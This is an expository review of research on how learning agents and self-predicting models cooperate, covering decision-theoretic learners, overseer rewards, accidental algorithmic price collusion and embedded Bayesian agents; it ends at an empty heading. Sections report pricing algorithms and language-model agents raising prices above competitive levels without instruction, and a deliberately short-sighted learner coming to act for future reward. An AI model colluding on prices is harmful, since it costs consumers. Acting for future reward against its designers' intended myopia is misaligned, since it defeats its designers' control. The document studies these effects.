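A ratifiable policy can earn less than the best policy even when the agent has nothing to gain by defecting. Suppose an agent and its copy get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A is ratifiable, but so are always choosing B and choosing A a third of the time. An agent that started out mostly choosing B could get stuck on B, earning 1 instead of 2.

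Letting agents remember earlier rounds makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure that they learn it. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent's choice depends on what both did in the previous round. This game has cooperative Nash equilibria, but agents that each maximise their own reward are notoriously unlikely to reach them.

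### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists in every Newcomblike process where small changes in policy have small effects, but a learner may be unable to reach one. Their first example is a version of Death in Damascus in which Death foresees the man's policy and surviving is worth 10. Choosing each city half the time is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one.

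Many simple learners are ε-greedy, meaning that they take the act with the highest estimated value but choose at random a small share ε of the time. Such a learner always favours one city. Death goes there, the other city comes to look safer, and the learner switches to it. Its policy can't converge because it never gives the two cities equal probability.

The probability that a softmax learner takes an act rises smoothly with the act's estimated value, and the learner becomes less random as its "temperature" falls. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy in this variant is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which is also the only ratifiable policy. In simulations with at least 20,000 runs for each cooling rate, the learner reliably found this policy if its temperature fell slowly enough.

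Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to take each act a third of the time. Near that policy, learning makes the agent's choices less even. They prove that softmax learners with cooling temperatures almost surely don't converge on this problem.

Bell and colleagues suspect the same of a more natural game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the agent's own probabilities. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −10. When the agent mostly plays rock, so does its opponent, and paper looks best. Once the agent moves to paper, scissors looks best. In five simulated runs, an ε-greedy learner that averaged its past rewards kept switching among the three acts, and each cycle took longer than the last. They have not proved that the switching continues forever.

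### Rewards from an overseer

In all these cases the agent receives the actual payoff as its reward. In practice, an overseer, either a person or a program, often decides how much reward an act deserves. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks which decision theory an agent follows if it maximises the reward from such an overseer. The agent uses a decision theory to choose the act, and the overseer uses one to estimate how much good the act did.

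If the overseer watches the whole encounter between the two cars, it knows the payoff and gives the same score whether it uses CDT or EDT. The agent's choice then depends on its own decision theory. An EDT agent plays Defensive because a high payoff is more likely given that choice, while a CDT agent plays Aggressive.

If the overseer sees only what its own car did, it has to estimate the payoff to score the act. An overseer that uses EDT and expects the cars to choose the same act 90% of the time gives 1.8 for Defensive and 1.2 for Aggressive. One that uses CDT and gives the other car an even chance of being Defensive gives 1 for Defensive and 2 for Aggressive. The agent's act causes the score, so CDT and EDT agents both choose the act with the higher score, which is Defensive under the EDT overseer and Aggressive under the CDT overseer.

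Once the car has played Defensive, an overseer who believes in CDT agrees with evidentialists that the other car probably did too and that the payoff was probably 2. She objects only to using this fact to choose the act. But if she rewards the car according to her best estimate of what happened, it will learn to choose as EDT recommends. To make it choose as CDT recommends, she has to give scores she considers inaccurate.

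Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to guide the agent's choices should have the overseer assign rewards before seeing the results, although this makes the rewards less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer uses both the act and the results, designers need to align both the overseer's decision theory and the agent's.

Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of the world, so his proofs do not describe learning. But for a learner, a score based only on the act removes the difficulty that Bell and colleagues describe, because Defensive then earns 1.8 and Aggressive 1.2 on every trial, even if the cars draw their random numbers separately. Oesterheld's proofs also leave out exact copies, because standard causal graphs can't represent a link that remains after the agent knows the code that both copies run. He expects the results to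 extend to graphs that include such links.

### Why the results differ

Each kind of learner in the table tries out variations of an act, a type or a policy. Whether it learns to cooperate depends mainly on whether the other agent's behaviour changes along with those variations.

| What the learner varies and credits | Does the other agent's act vary with it? | What the learner comes to do |
|---|---|---|
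| Its own acts, with separate random draws (Bell and colleagues; Meyer and colleagues, own payoffs) | No | Aggressive, if it settles |
| Its own acts, with shared random draws | Always | Defensive |
| Its own acts, with a partner that matches them at a fixed rate (Oesterheld; Meyer and colleagues, Newcomb version) | At that rate | Defensive above 75% |
| Its own acts, rewarded with both payoffs (Meyer and colleagues) | No | Defensive |
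| Its own acts, scored by an EDT overseer who sees nothing else (Oesterheld) | Only in the overseer's estimate | Defensive if the overseer expects a match above 75% |
| Types, through selection (Skyrms; Albert and Heiner) | As often as types meet their own kind or predictors recognise them | Defensive when Δ is above 1/2; one box |
| The policy that both copies run | Yes | Defensive |

Oesterheld's 2018 result and the theorem about ratifiable policies are compatible, though they may seem to contradict each other because both concern agents that repeat what has worked. Bell and colleagues' agents also choose the act with the highest expected reward given that act, but their estimates reflect the policy they currently follow. Given that policy, a single random draw carries no further information about the prediction or the copy, so the policy has the same role as the craving in the tickle defence.

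This creates a problem for a company that trains its cars with separate random draws and then turns exploration off before selling them. During training, Aggressive earns 1 more than Defensive, so the cars learn to choose Aggressive. On the road, with exploration off, two of these cars in the same situation always act alike. They would each earn 2 by choosing Defensive, but they choose Aggressive and each earn 1.

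### Learning the value of whole policies

One remedy is to estimate the value of policies instead of acts. Bell and colleagues mention recent work on networks that predict expected reward from a description of the whole policy. In principle these networks avoid the failures above, but Bell and colleagues are unsure how practical they are. A table of act values for the two cars has only two entries, but a policy can be any probability between 0 and 1, and a real driving policy has far more possibilities.

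In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on Newcomb's problem. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis about the world a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also hold a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. It scores each policy by the lowest expected reward under any hypothesis in the set, then follows the policy with the highest score. The agent chose the optimal policy and did better than the agents based on classical decision theories. Aryal and colleagues present it as a proof of concept for problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. They also give the agent a model of what type of environment it is in, so the result doesn't show that an agent could discover from rewards alone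 that its policy affects the prediction.

Preparing for the worst case can also prevent cooperation. Suppose a car doesn't know whether the other car is its copy or one that always plays Aggressive. Always playing Defensive yields 2 against the copy and 0 against the other type, while always playing Aggressive yields 1 against both. A car that maximizes its worst-case reward therefore plays Aggressive, whereas one that maximizes its expected reward plays Defensive whenever it thinks the other car is more likely than not to be its copy.

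*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether a causal reasoner with the right beliefs about where it is (self-locating beliefs) could justify the policy that was best at the outset. The agent's policy determines the policies of its "dependants", such as copies or predictors, through a fixed function for each one. For a perfect copy, the function returns the agent's own policy unchanged.

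The example of the two cars shows how such beliefs could help. Suppose a car's only goal is to maximize Anna's payoff, but it can't tell whether it is Anna's car or the copy that her car is about to meet. If it is Anna's car, playing Defensive lowers her payoff by 1. If it is the copy, playing Defensive raises her payoff by 2. With even odds, Defensive is better for Anna by half a point on average, so CDT recommends it. These are the same −1 and +2 that a learning algorithm adds when it credits both cars' acts. The argument fails if each car serves its own owner, because playing Defensive then lowers that owner's payoff by 1 whichever car it is.

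## Can separate learning algorithms come to cooperate by accident?

Separate learning algorithms can come to cooperate by accident if they tend to try the same acts at the same time. Each algorithm then credits its own act with a payoff that partly came from the other's act, even though it has no model of the other. Economists have studied this effect mainly in simulated markets, where cooperation means competing sellers all charge high prices.

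Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price, and their profits match the two cars' payoffs, with the high price in place of Defensive. Each seller runs its own program, which records the average profit at each price but has no data on the other seller's price. If both programs switch between the prices at random and at unrelated times, the high price earns an average of 1 and the low price an average of 2, so both programs learn to charge the low price.

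If both sellers happen to switch prices at the same times, each earns an average of 2 at the high price and 1 at the low price. Both programs therefore favour the high price, although a seller that cut its price alone would earn 3. Because the sellers always leave the high price together, neither ever earns the 0 that comes from charging the high price while the other charges less, so both programs keep overestimating the high price's value.

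### Sellers that experiment in step

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers with no costs and 91 possible prices, from $0.10 to $1.00. Each seller's sales were

0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × the other's price.

The Nash equilibrium price is $0.40, and the price that maximizes joint profit is $0.80. Each seller used a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. In each period, the algorithm chose the price with the highest score, which was the price's average past profit plus a bonus for prices it had seldom tried. The algorithm's only feedback was that seller's own profit, with a random error added.

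The size of that error largely determined the outcome. The table gives results from 500 runs at each noise level, after 2 million periods.

| Largest random error in profit | Median price | Runs with prices less than a cent apart |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 | $0.47 | 3% |
| ±1 | $0.64 | 25% |
| ±0.4 | $0.70 | 54% |
| ±0.1 | $0.75 | 69% |

The demand formula explains why matching prices end up high. If the other seller always charges $0.40, a seller's sales are 0.72 − 0.9p at price p, and its profit is highest at $0.40. If the two sellers' prices are always equal, its sales are 0.48 − 0.3p, and its profit is highest at $0.80. Raising the price then seems to lose only a third as many sales as it would if the other seller's price stayed the same.

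Hansen and colleagues also proved that, with two prices and no noise, the sellers must end up matching each other's prices. Each seller tries both prices once in the first two periods. With the cars' payoffs, if they try them in the same order, both record 2 for the high price and 1 for the low one. If they try them in opposite orders, both record 0 for the high price and 3 for the low one. Either way their records are identical, so from the third period on they are in effect copies with the same input and always charge the same price. The high price then always earns 2 and the low price 1, so any misleading early results matter less and less, and the share of periods with a low price shrinks to zero.

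Noise gives the sellers different records, so they change prices at different times and discover that a high price does badly when only one seller charges it. Random exploration had the same effect in these simulations. When each seller picked a random price 1% of the time and otherwise charged the price with the best average, prices stayed at about $0.41 at every noise level.

Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of the effect in Amazon data on 830 products, comparing the prices of the two top-listed sellers of each product. The correlations between the two sellers' prices clustered near 0 and near 1, and these sellers charged relatively more where demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews. This fits the theory, but the data do not show which algorithms the sellers used or what their costs were.

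### When experiments only partly coincide

Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, studied sellers that keep making small experimental price changes and fit a straight line to their own sales. If a seller can't see a competitor's price and their experiments are correlated, it ends up pricing as if the competitor's price moved with its own. Suppose two such sellers face the demand above, experiment equally strongly, and have a correlation of ρ between their experiments. In equilibrium, each charges

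0.48 / (1.2 − 0.6ρ).

This is $0.40 when ρ is 0, $0.53 when it is 0.5 and $0.80 when it is 1. The correlation plays much the same role as the dependence Δ, but the seller has no beliefs about its competitor. If the sellers see each other's prices or experiment independently, they reach the Nash equilibrium.

Light and Wang give several reasons why real sellers' experiments may coincide. Platforms limit how often software can update prices, so many sellers update theirs in batches at the same times. Sellers may also use the same pricing service, reset their prices overnight, or join the same sales events, such as Black Friday.

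Correlation can also develop after independent experiments. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers who first charge independent random prices. Each then repeatedly fits a demand curve to its own sales and charges the best price according to that curve. If they all start too low, their prices rise together, which makes a high price look better than it is. With two sellers, at least a quarter of the possible pairs of average starting prices lead to prices above the competitive level. Simulations based on the Boston rental market also produced high prices.

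### Spontaneous coupling

Random exploration doesn't always stop learners' estimates from becoming linked. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) found this linking, which they call spontaneous coupling, in pairs of Q-learners that explore independently and update only the estimate for the act they have just taken. With the cars' payoffs, the cycle goes as follows.

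1. Both cars favour Defensive and value it at nearly 2.
2. Now and then a car tries Aggressive at random and gets 3, so its estimate for Aggressive slowly rises above the one for Defensive.
3. One car switches to Aggressive. The other now gets 0 for Defensive, so it soon switches too.
4. Both get 1 for Aggressive in almost every round, and that estimate falls quickly. They rarely try Defensive, so its estimate hardly changes.
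5. Aggressive drops below Defensive for both cars at about the same time, and they return to Defensive together.

Because they return together, neither car learns how badly Defensive does against an Aggressive car.

Banchio and Mantegazza analyzed this cycle with a continuous-time approximation in which both learners start with the same estimates. They used a two-player version of the public goods game, in which the shared pot grows by a factor g. Lasting cooperation is possible only if the exploration rate is below

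1 − √((2 − g)/g).

When g is 4/3, the payoffs are the same as the cars' but on a different scale, and the threshold is about 29%. Above it, both cars always end up Aggressive. Below it, the starting estimates determine whether they end up Aggressive or in the cycle. At an exploration rate of 10%, cars in the cycle would favour Defensive about 94% of the time. If the learners start with different estimates, their behaviour becomes chaotic, but the averages in simulations are similar.

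The cycle disappears if each car also works out what its other act would have earned. Both estimates then change equally often, and every update for Aggressive is 1 higher than the one for Defensive, so Aggressive ends up with the higher estimate. Like CDT, this algorithm compares the two acts while holding the other car's act fixed. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners of this kind reach the dominant act in any game where every player has one. They also apply the idea to a market with 100 possible prices and a unit cost of 2, where sellers that learn this way settle at 2.03 or 2.13.

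Whether learners come to cooperate also depends on when they update. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) simulated Q-learners without memory that changed their prices at independent times, and prices fell to roughly the competitive level. In a version with two prices, the learners first updated together for 100,000 rounds and went through the usual cycles. Once the timing became independent, they ended up charging the low price most of the time. When a seller returned to the high price, its competitor was still charging the low one, so the high price no longer paid off. The paper concludes that this kind of cooperation is unlikely in retail, where sellers change prices at different moments, but notes that participants in repeated auctions do act at the same time.

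### A learner that plays against its own last act

A single learner can make the same mistake. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had a learner play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous act. The payoffs are the cars' payoffs on another scale. Playing Defensive lowers the learner's current reward by 1 and raises its reward in the next round by 2, but the researchers made it count only the current reward, so it should play Aggressive. They treat cooperation as failing the test, because designers may make a learner short-sighted precisely so that it has no reason to change its future circumstances.

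Ordinary policy gradient learners almost always passed. Q-learning with 10% exploration failed in 10 of 30 runs, often playing Defensive in 80 to 90% of rounds. It failed only when it started with one invented memory of playing Aggressive after Aggressive and its first round counted as following Defensive. Otherwise, it always learned to play Aggressive.

In the cooperative runs, the learner estimated the value of both acts at about 1.86 on the cars' scale. It averaged results over its whole history, and whenever it favoured one act for a long stretch, its current act usually matched its previous one. The average for Defensive therefore contained mostly 2s, while the average for Aggressive contained many 1s. Pooling the records of a cautious and a bold software release creates the same misleading comparison, except that here the two records come from different phases of one learner's history.

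Population-based training failed more often. This method trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth. Cooperation was most common with large populations and frequent replacement. One reason is that scores reflect the effects of earlier acts, so a learner that has just been Defensive scores better. In a control experiment that supported this explanation, a policy gradient method replaced the selection step. Cooperation appeared when the method maximized total reward over several rounds, but not when it maximized reward over a single round.

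Population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it responds to the correlation between a learner's policy and its previous act. The training selects among types of learner, each partnered with its own past self. A learner that is Defensive now was probably Defensive in the previous round, so it tends to score 2, while a habitually Aggressive one scores 1.

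The researchers broke the link by rotating learners through copies of the game, so that each one faced another learner's last action. With this change, none of the Q-learning runs ended in mostly cooperative play. Cooperation also became rare under population-based training, though it still reached 20% in small populations with a comparison after every round.

### Accident or punishment?

Learners can also keep prices high through threats. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Emilio Calvano and three co-authors found in 2020 that Q-learners that can react to past prices learn to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. Like grim trigger, this punishment gives sellers a causal reason to cooperate.

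Q-learners without memory can't follow such a strategy. When one of them starts charging less, the other soon does too, only because its own high price is no longer profitable. But Banchio and Mantegazza say the outcomes of spontaneous coupling are indistinguishable from those of a market in which sellers use punishment but monitor one another imperfectly.

Researchers can test for punishment by forcing one trained seller to cut its price and watching the response. Conjeaud and colleagues ran this test on Q-learners that could react to each other's prices. The pattern of punishment and return survived even with independent timing when sellers saw the current price, but it mostly disappeared when they saw only an average of recent prices.

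Some economists doubt that the punishment is real. *Less than meets the eye* (2024) argues that in simulations like Calvano's, simultaneous experiments and slow learning produce both the high prices and the apparent punishment, neither of which causes the other. Conjeaud and colleagues cite a finding by Epivent and Lambin that such learners also respond to price rises as if punishing them, which would make little sense as a way to keep prices high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, maintain that learners with random exploration do acquire genuinely collusive strategies.

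In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues question the common view that high prices require either threats or mistakes. According to Baek and colleagues' summary of the result, prices can rise above the competitive level when one seller commits to a standard learning algorithm and the other responds nearly optimally to it.

### Would longer training remove it?

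Critics object that accidental cooperation is simply failed learning, and much of the evidence supports them. In Hansen and colleagues' least noisy market, each seller earned only 81% of what it could have earned against its competitor's actual prices. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found in *Collusion by mistake* that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that Q-learners with enough random exploration don't collude.

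But more time doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. Hansen and colleagues got almost the same prices after 10 million periods as after 2 million, and in their two-price case without noise, the high price lasts forever. Spontaneous coupling is also permanent in Banchio and Mantegazza's model if the exploration rate stays below the threshold. Krueger and colleagues extended some Q-learning runs from 3,000 to 50,000 rounds and still saw cooperation, though they did not prove that it would last. Conitzer and Oesterheld expected typical learners, including Q-learners with random exploration, to reach the bad equilibrium in a similar game. These results suggest that whether learners reach it depends on how much they explore.

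Wu and Zeevi's *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for sellers that estimate demand while ignoring their competitors' prices. If the sellers keep experimenting strongly enough, prices become competitive, but the sellers continually lose some revenue to the experiments. If the experiments shrink too quickly, prices can settle at many different levels. In simulations with the same demand and a standard schedule of shrinking experiments, one run ended near the competitive price and another near the collusive one.

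Wu and Zeevi also let sellers choose whether to take competitors' prices into account. A seller earns more by doing so, whatever kind of competitor it faces, and when all sellers do it, prices become competitive. Accidental cooperation is therefore fragile where sellers can see one another's prices and choose better software.

### Language models that set prices

Language models can also come to set high prices without being told to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses experiments by Fish and colleagues in which small changes to the prompt substantially changed how far prices rose. The models wrote more about keeping prices up and reacting to competitors under one prompt, and more about undercutting and exploring under another. This resembles reasoning about reward and punishment, but the text doesn't prove what caused the models' prices.

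*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a price elevation of 57% for two patient agents based on GPT-5-mini, compared with −29% for two short-sighted ones. Two patient agents instructed to avoid collusion also had a price elevation of −29%. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger tended to hold the high price and the smaller tended to follow.

These results suggest a mechanism other than spontaneous coupling. Banchio and Mantegazza's threshold doesn't depend on how much weight learners give to future rewards, and Krueger and colleagues' learners cooperated while counting only the current reward. If language models raise prices only when they give weight to future rewards, they are probably responding to predictions of their competitor's next move. Correlation could still contribute when sellers use the same model, and Wu and Zeevi cite work by Cao and Hu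 showing that a shared AI model can raise prices. Repeating Conjeaud and colleagues' timing test with language models would help distinguish these explanations, because independent timing should end spontaneous coupling but largely preserve responses to visible prices.

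## Why would a model that predicts its own actions treat them as evidence?

A model that predicts its own actions treats them as evidence because it uses the same beliefs to predict its actions and what will happen around it. If those beliefs link its actions to a partner's, supposing that it will cooperate raises the probability it assigns to the partner cooperating.

The learners in the last two sections don't predict their own actions. A Q-learner stores a value for each action. Even a learner with a model of its surroundings usually treats its own action as a free input to that model, which returns what would probably follow.

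A sequence model learns to predict what comes next in long records of alternating acts and observations. An agent built on a language model works this way, since one network can both produce the agent's acts and predict the replies. Predicting one's own future acts along with the rest of the world is called self-prediction.

### Updating on a planned act

Suppose a car's model contains two equally likely hypotheses. Either both cars are cautious and play Defensive 90% of the time, or both are bold and play it 10% of the time. These are the two software releases from an earlier example, but now the car can't read its release number. It evaluates Defensive in three steps.

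1. It supposes that it plays Defensive. By Bayes' rule, the probability that both cars are cautious rises from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 90%.
2. It forecasts the other car's act. The chance of Defensive is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.
3. It works out the expected payoff, 2 × 0.82 = 1.64.

If the car instead supposes that it will play Aggressive, the probability of "both cautious" falls to 10% and the chance that the other car plays Defensive falls to 18%, so the expected payoff is 1.36. The car therefore plays Defensive. A learner that treats its action as a free input leaves the hypotheses at 50% each, so it expects 1 from Defensive and 2 from Aggressive.

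This kind of evidence can weaken. After one round in which both cars play Defensive, the odds that they are cautious are 81 to 1. Supposing that it will play Aggressive now only reduces the odds to 9 to 1, so the car still gives the other an 82% chance of playing Defensive. Aggressive has an expected score of 2.64, compared with about 1.80 for Defensive. The car has learned from its own behavior which release it probably has, and this has the same effect as reading the release number.

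The model's action remains evidence about the other car's action if the model is sure that both cars follow the same deterministic rule but unsure which rule it is. When the model supposes that it will turn Aggressive, the only rules left are those under which both cars turn Aggressive now, however often they have been Defensive before. The model must still give some probability to actions it has never taken, because it can't condition on an action with zero probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which sets out a general theory of agents that predict their own actions, calls this condition a grain of uncertainty.

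### Beliefs about whole universes

In this theory, developed mainly at Google, a universe is a complete hypothesis about how the agent and everything around it behave. An embedded Bayesian agent gives each universe a probability and updates these probabilities after its own acts as well as after its observations. Write h for the history so far, a for the agent's next act, e for the next observation and w(λ) for the probability of universe λ. The agent forecasts e by

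Σ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a), summed over the universes λ.

An agent that treats its acts as interventions uses w(λ | h) instead. Both agents account for an act's effects within each universe. They differ only in whether the act also changes the probabilities they assign to the universes.

The theory adopts the action-evidential rule of Everitt and colleagues because it allows similar agents to cooperate and fits current sequence models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The rule also avoids FDT's problem of supposing a false mathematical output, because the agent is unsure which program it is running.

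The theory measures how closely an agent's beliefs tie its own policy π to its environment ν, which may contain other agents. For one universe, the degree of functional similarity is

log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ].

The average over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the only possibilities are "both cautious" and "both bold", at 50% each, the average is 1 bit. If those two have a probability of 40% each and the two mixed pairs have 10% each, the average is about 0.28 bits.

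High mutual information doesn't always favour cooperation. If the model were sure that one car is cautious and the other bold, without knowing which is which, it would again be 1 bit, but playing Defensive would be evidence that the other car is Aggressive. The choice between the acts depends on the dependence Δ, which can be negative.

Linked beliefs can also improve predictions. An agent's total prediction error, measured in bits, is at most −log₂ of the probability it first gave to the true universe. In the example with two possibilities, this limit is 1 bit. An agent that kept separate beliefs about itself and the other car would give each of the four combinations a probability of 25%, so its limit would be 2 bits. These are upper limits, so the actual reduction in error may be smaller. An agent that expects similarity also learns more slowly when there is none.

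### Why simple hypotheses favour copies

Agents need starting probabilities, and the theory assigns higher ones to universes with shorter descriptions. Under the Solomonoff prior, a standard way of making this precise, each additional bit in a universe's shortest description roughly halves its probability. A universe with two copies of a program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs of the same length, because its description needs to include the program only once.

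*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that under this prior an agent's beliefs about itself and its environment are never fully separate. For some pairs of policy and environment, the degree of similarity can be arbitrarily large. This holds whichever programming language is used to measure the descriptions. The result doesn't imply that the agent will consider a particular partner likely to be a copy.

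A small example shows how strongly the preference for simplicity favors copies. Suppose each car's program takes 8 bits to write down, and one more bit records whether the second car runs the same program as the first. A universe with copies takes 9 bits to describe, and one with separately described programs takes 17. Each universe with copies is therefore 2⁸ = 256 times as likely as each universe with separately described programs. But for each program in the first car, the second car could have any of 256 separately described programs, so the two kinds of universe each get half the total probability.

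Longer programs would give the same split, because the growing number of possible partners offsets the saving in length. The starting probability of a copy depends on how many bits it takes to express "the same program again". So the theory's argument that two identical agents take only about half as many bits to describe as two different ones doesn't by itself make copies overwhelmingly likely. But a probability of one half, or even much less, can be enough for cooperation.

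### Learning that the partner is a copy

In one of the theory's main examples, two identical agents play the cars' game repeatedly, but each cares only about its payoff in the current round, so the prospect of later punishment or reward doesn't affect its choice. Neither agent knows that the other is a copy. Each initially assigns this a probability α and assumes that, if the other is not a copy, its policy was drawn independently from the same pool of deterministic policies.

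Both agents start out Aggressive if α is small. Let m be the chance that a policy drawn from the pool would have been Aggressive in every round so far. The probability that the other agent is a copy is then

α / (α + (1 − α)m).

This is also Δ, because a copy is certain to match the agent's next act and an independent partner's act doesn't depend on it. Defensive scores higher once the probability passes 1/2. Suppose α is 10%, 5% of the policies in the pool always answer Aggressive with Aggressive, and half of the remaining ones switch to Defensive in each round.

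| Rounds in which both were Aggressive | Chance that a policy from the pool would do this (m) | Probability that the other is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 17% |
| 2 | 28.8% | 28% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 40% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 50.4% |

Both agents switch to Defensive in the fifth round and stay there. Four rounds of mutual aggression have convinced each agent that the other is probably a copy, because an independent partner would probably have done something different by then. If α were below about 4.8%, the agents would remain Aggressive forever, since m never falls below 5%. If α were one half, they would switch after one round.

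This kind of agent loses little against a stranger that is always Aggressive. It plays Defensive in round five and gets 0 instead of 1. The mismatch proves that the stranger isn't a copy, so the agent plays Aggressive from then on. A program that imitates a copy for a while and then turns Aggressive could gain 1 in the same way, but only once.

A learner that treats its acts as free inputs can end up behaving the same way, but it must assign the same starting probability α to the hypothesis that its surroundings copy whatever it does. It then plays Defensive because it believes this will cause the other car to do so, which is false when the two act at the same moment. The theory's defence of the evidential version is that "the other agent is like me" is a natural, simple hypothesis and easier to justify than "the world copies my act".

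### Embedded equilibria

The theory calls the state where such agents end up a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this state, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are linked to those of others, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. The definition extends Spohn's dependency equilibrium to beliefs that agents learn, and like Spohn's, it allows both cars to always play Defensive.

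An embedded equilibrium adds an agreed method for judging acts that nobody takes. All the agents share a probability distribution over the universes that the situation allows, which might be only those in which both cars run the same software. When a car considers an act it would never take, it uses this distribution to infer what the others would be doing. The result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium if the distribution treats the agents' policies as independent, but both cars can be Defensive if it treats them as correlated.

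According to the convergence theorem, embedded Bayesian agents in a repeated game come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If they also all share the same beliefs, their behaviour approaches that of an embedded equilibrium.

The theorem assumes that each agent gave the true universe a positive probability from the start, a condition called the grain of truth. This condition is hard to satisfy because the true universe contains the agent itself. The first small example above fails it. Its two hypotheses describe cars that are Defensive 90% or 10% of the time, but the actual car always picks the larger of 1.64 and 1.36, which neither hypothesis describes. Adding a hypothesis that describes this behavior changes the car's forecasts, which may change its choice and make the new hypothesis wrong as well.

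*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids this circularity by constructing a predictor that can consistently forecast agents that use the same predictor. However, no computer can run it, and all the agents must share it. Practical approximations will probably lack the grain of truth, and it is an open question how much of the theory still holds for them.

The agents may also converge on something bad. In the example with copies, permanent aggression is a subjective embedded equilibrium too. The problem gets worse when agents have to learn their rewards as well as one another's behaviour, because any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that any departure from its habits would be disastrous, so it never departs from them and never finds out that it was wrong.

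Treating acts as evidence can make this trap harder to escape. A car might take playing Defensive as evidence that it is in a universe where Defensive cars do badly. Random exploration would test that belief, but it can be dangerous, and a random act may not provide the same evidence as a deliberate one.

### Prediction followed by improvement

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested a learning method inspired by this theory and called it predictive policy improvement. It starts with a sequence model that predicts actions, observations and rewards, trained on games between randomly chosen simple strategies. The method then repeats three steps.

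1. For each act available now, the agent uses the model to simulate how the game would continue and averages the rewards.
2. It multiplies the model's forecast probability of each act by exp(β × the act's estimated value), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β favours valuable acts more strongly.
3. It plays games this way and retrains the model on all the games so far, so the model learns to predict the improved behaviour.

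Suppose the model assigns equal probability to Defensive and Aggressive, but Defensive scores 0.5 higher in its simulations. With β = 2, the agent plays Defensive about 73% of the time. The next version of the model will predict Defensive more often, and the method improves on that prediction again.

The agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent, and the rest were against simple strategies whose behaviour in each round depended only on the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced. They learned to cooperate with each other.

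The agents learned to defect when the researchers removed the simple strategies or told them at the start whom they were playing. Both results count against the idea that the agents cooperated because they were similar. If similarity were the reason, learning that its partner was another learning agent should have made an agent more ready to cooperate. Agents trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, which doesn't use a model that predicts actions and observations together, also cooperated in the mixed group.

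Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation to mutual adaptation instead. They reproduced it in stages:

- An agent trained only against the simple strategies learned to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and adjust to it.
- A new agent trained against a frozen copy of this one learned to extort it. It behaved so that the frozen agent did best by cooperating, and kept the larger share of the reward for itself.
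- When two extorting agents trained against each other, each one's pressure pushed the other towards cooperation, both within a game and over the course of training.

Telling an agent whom it faces removes its need to adapt during the game, and an opponent can extort it only through that adaptation. This kind of cooperation has an ordinary causal basis, because what one agent does now changes what the other does later. The experiment therefore shows that a self-predicting agent can learn to cooperate, but not that it uses its own actions as evidence about a similar partner.

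### Planning with foundation models

In a later study, *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) examined agents based on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. When these agents planned optimally in simplified social dilemmas, they consistently settled on stable cooperation, whereas classical game theory predicts mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues explain this with the embedded Bayesian agent, which infers from behaviour whether its partner is similar. If so, while planning, it treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the partner will cooperate too.

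This is what the theory predicts for agents that give similarity enough weight. But Weis and colleagues show that mutual adaptation can also produce stable cooperation in repeated games. To separate the two explanations, one could make the agents value only the current round, as in the example with α. An agent would then gain nothing by trying to influence its partner's later acts, but evidence of similarity would matter as much as before. One could also pair an agent with a partner that adapts just as readily but usually makes different choices.

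There is also evidence from models not trained in these games. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel found that seven leading models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves.

### When a model mistakes its own guess for knowledge

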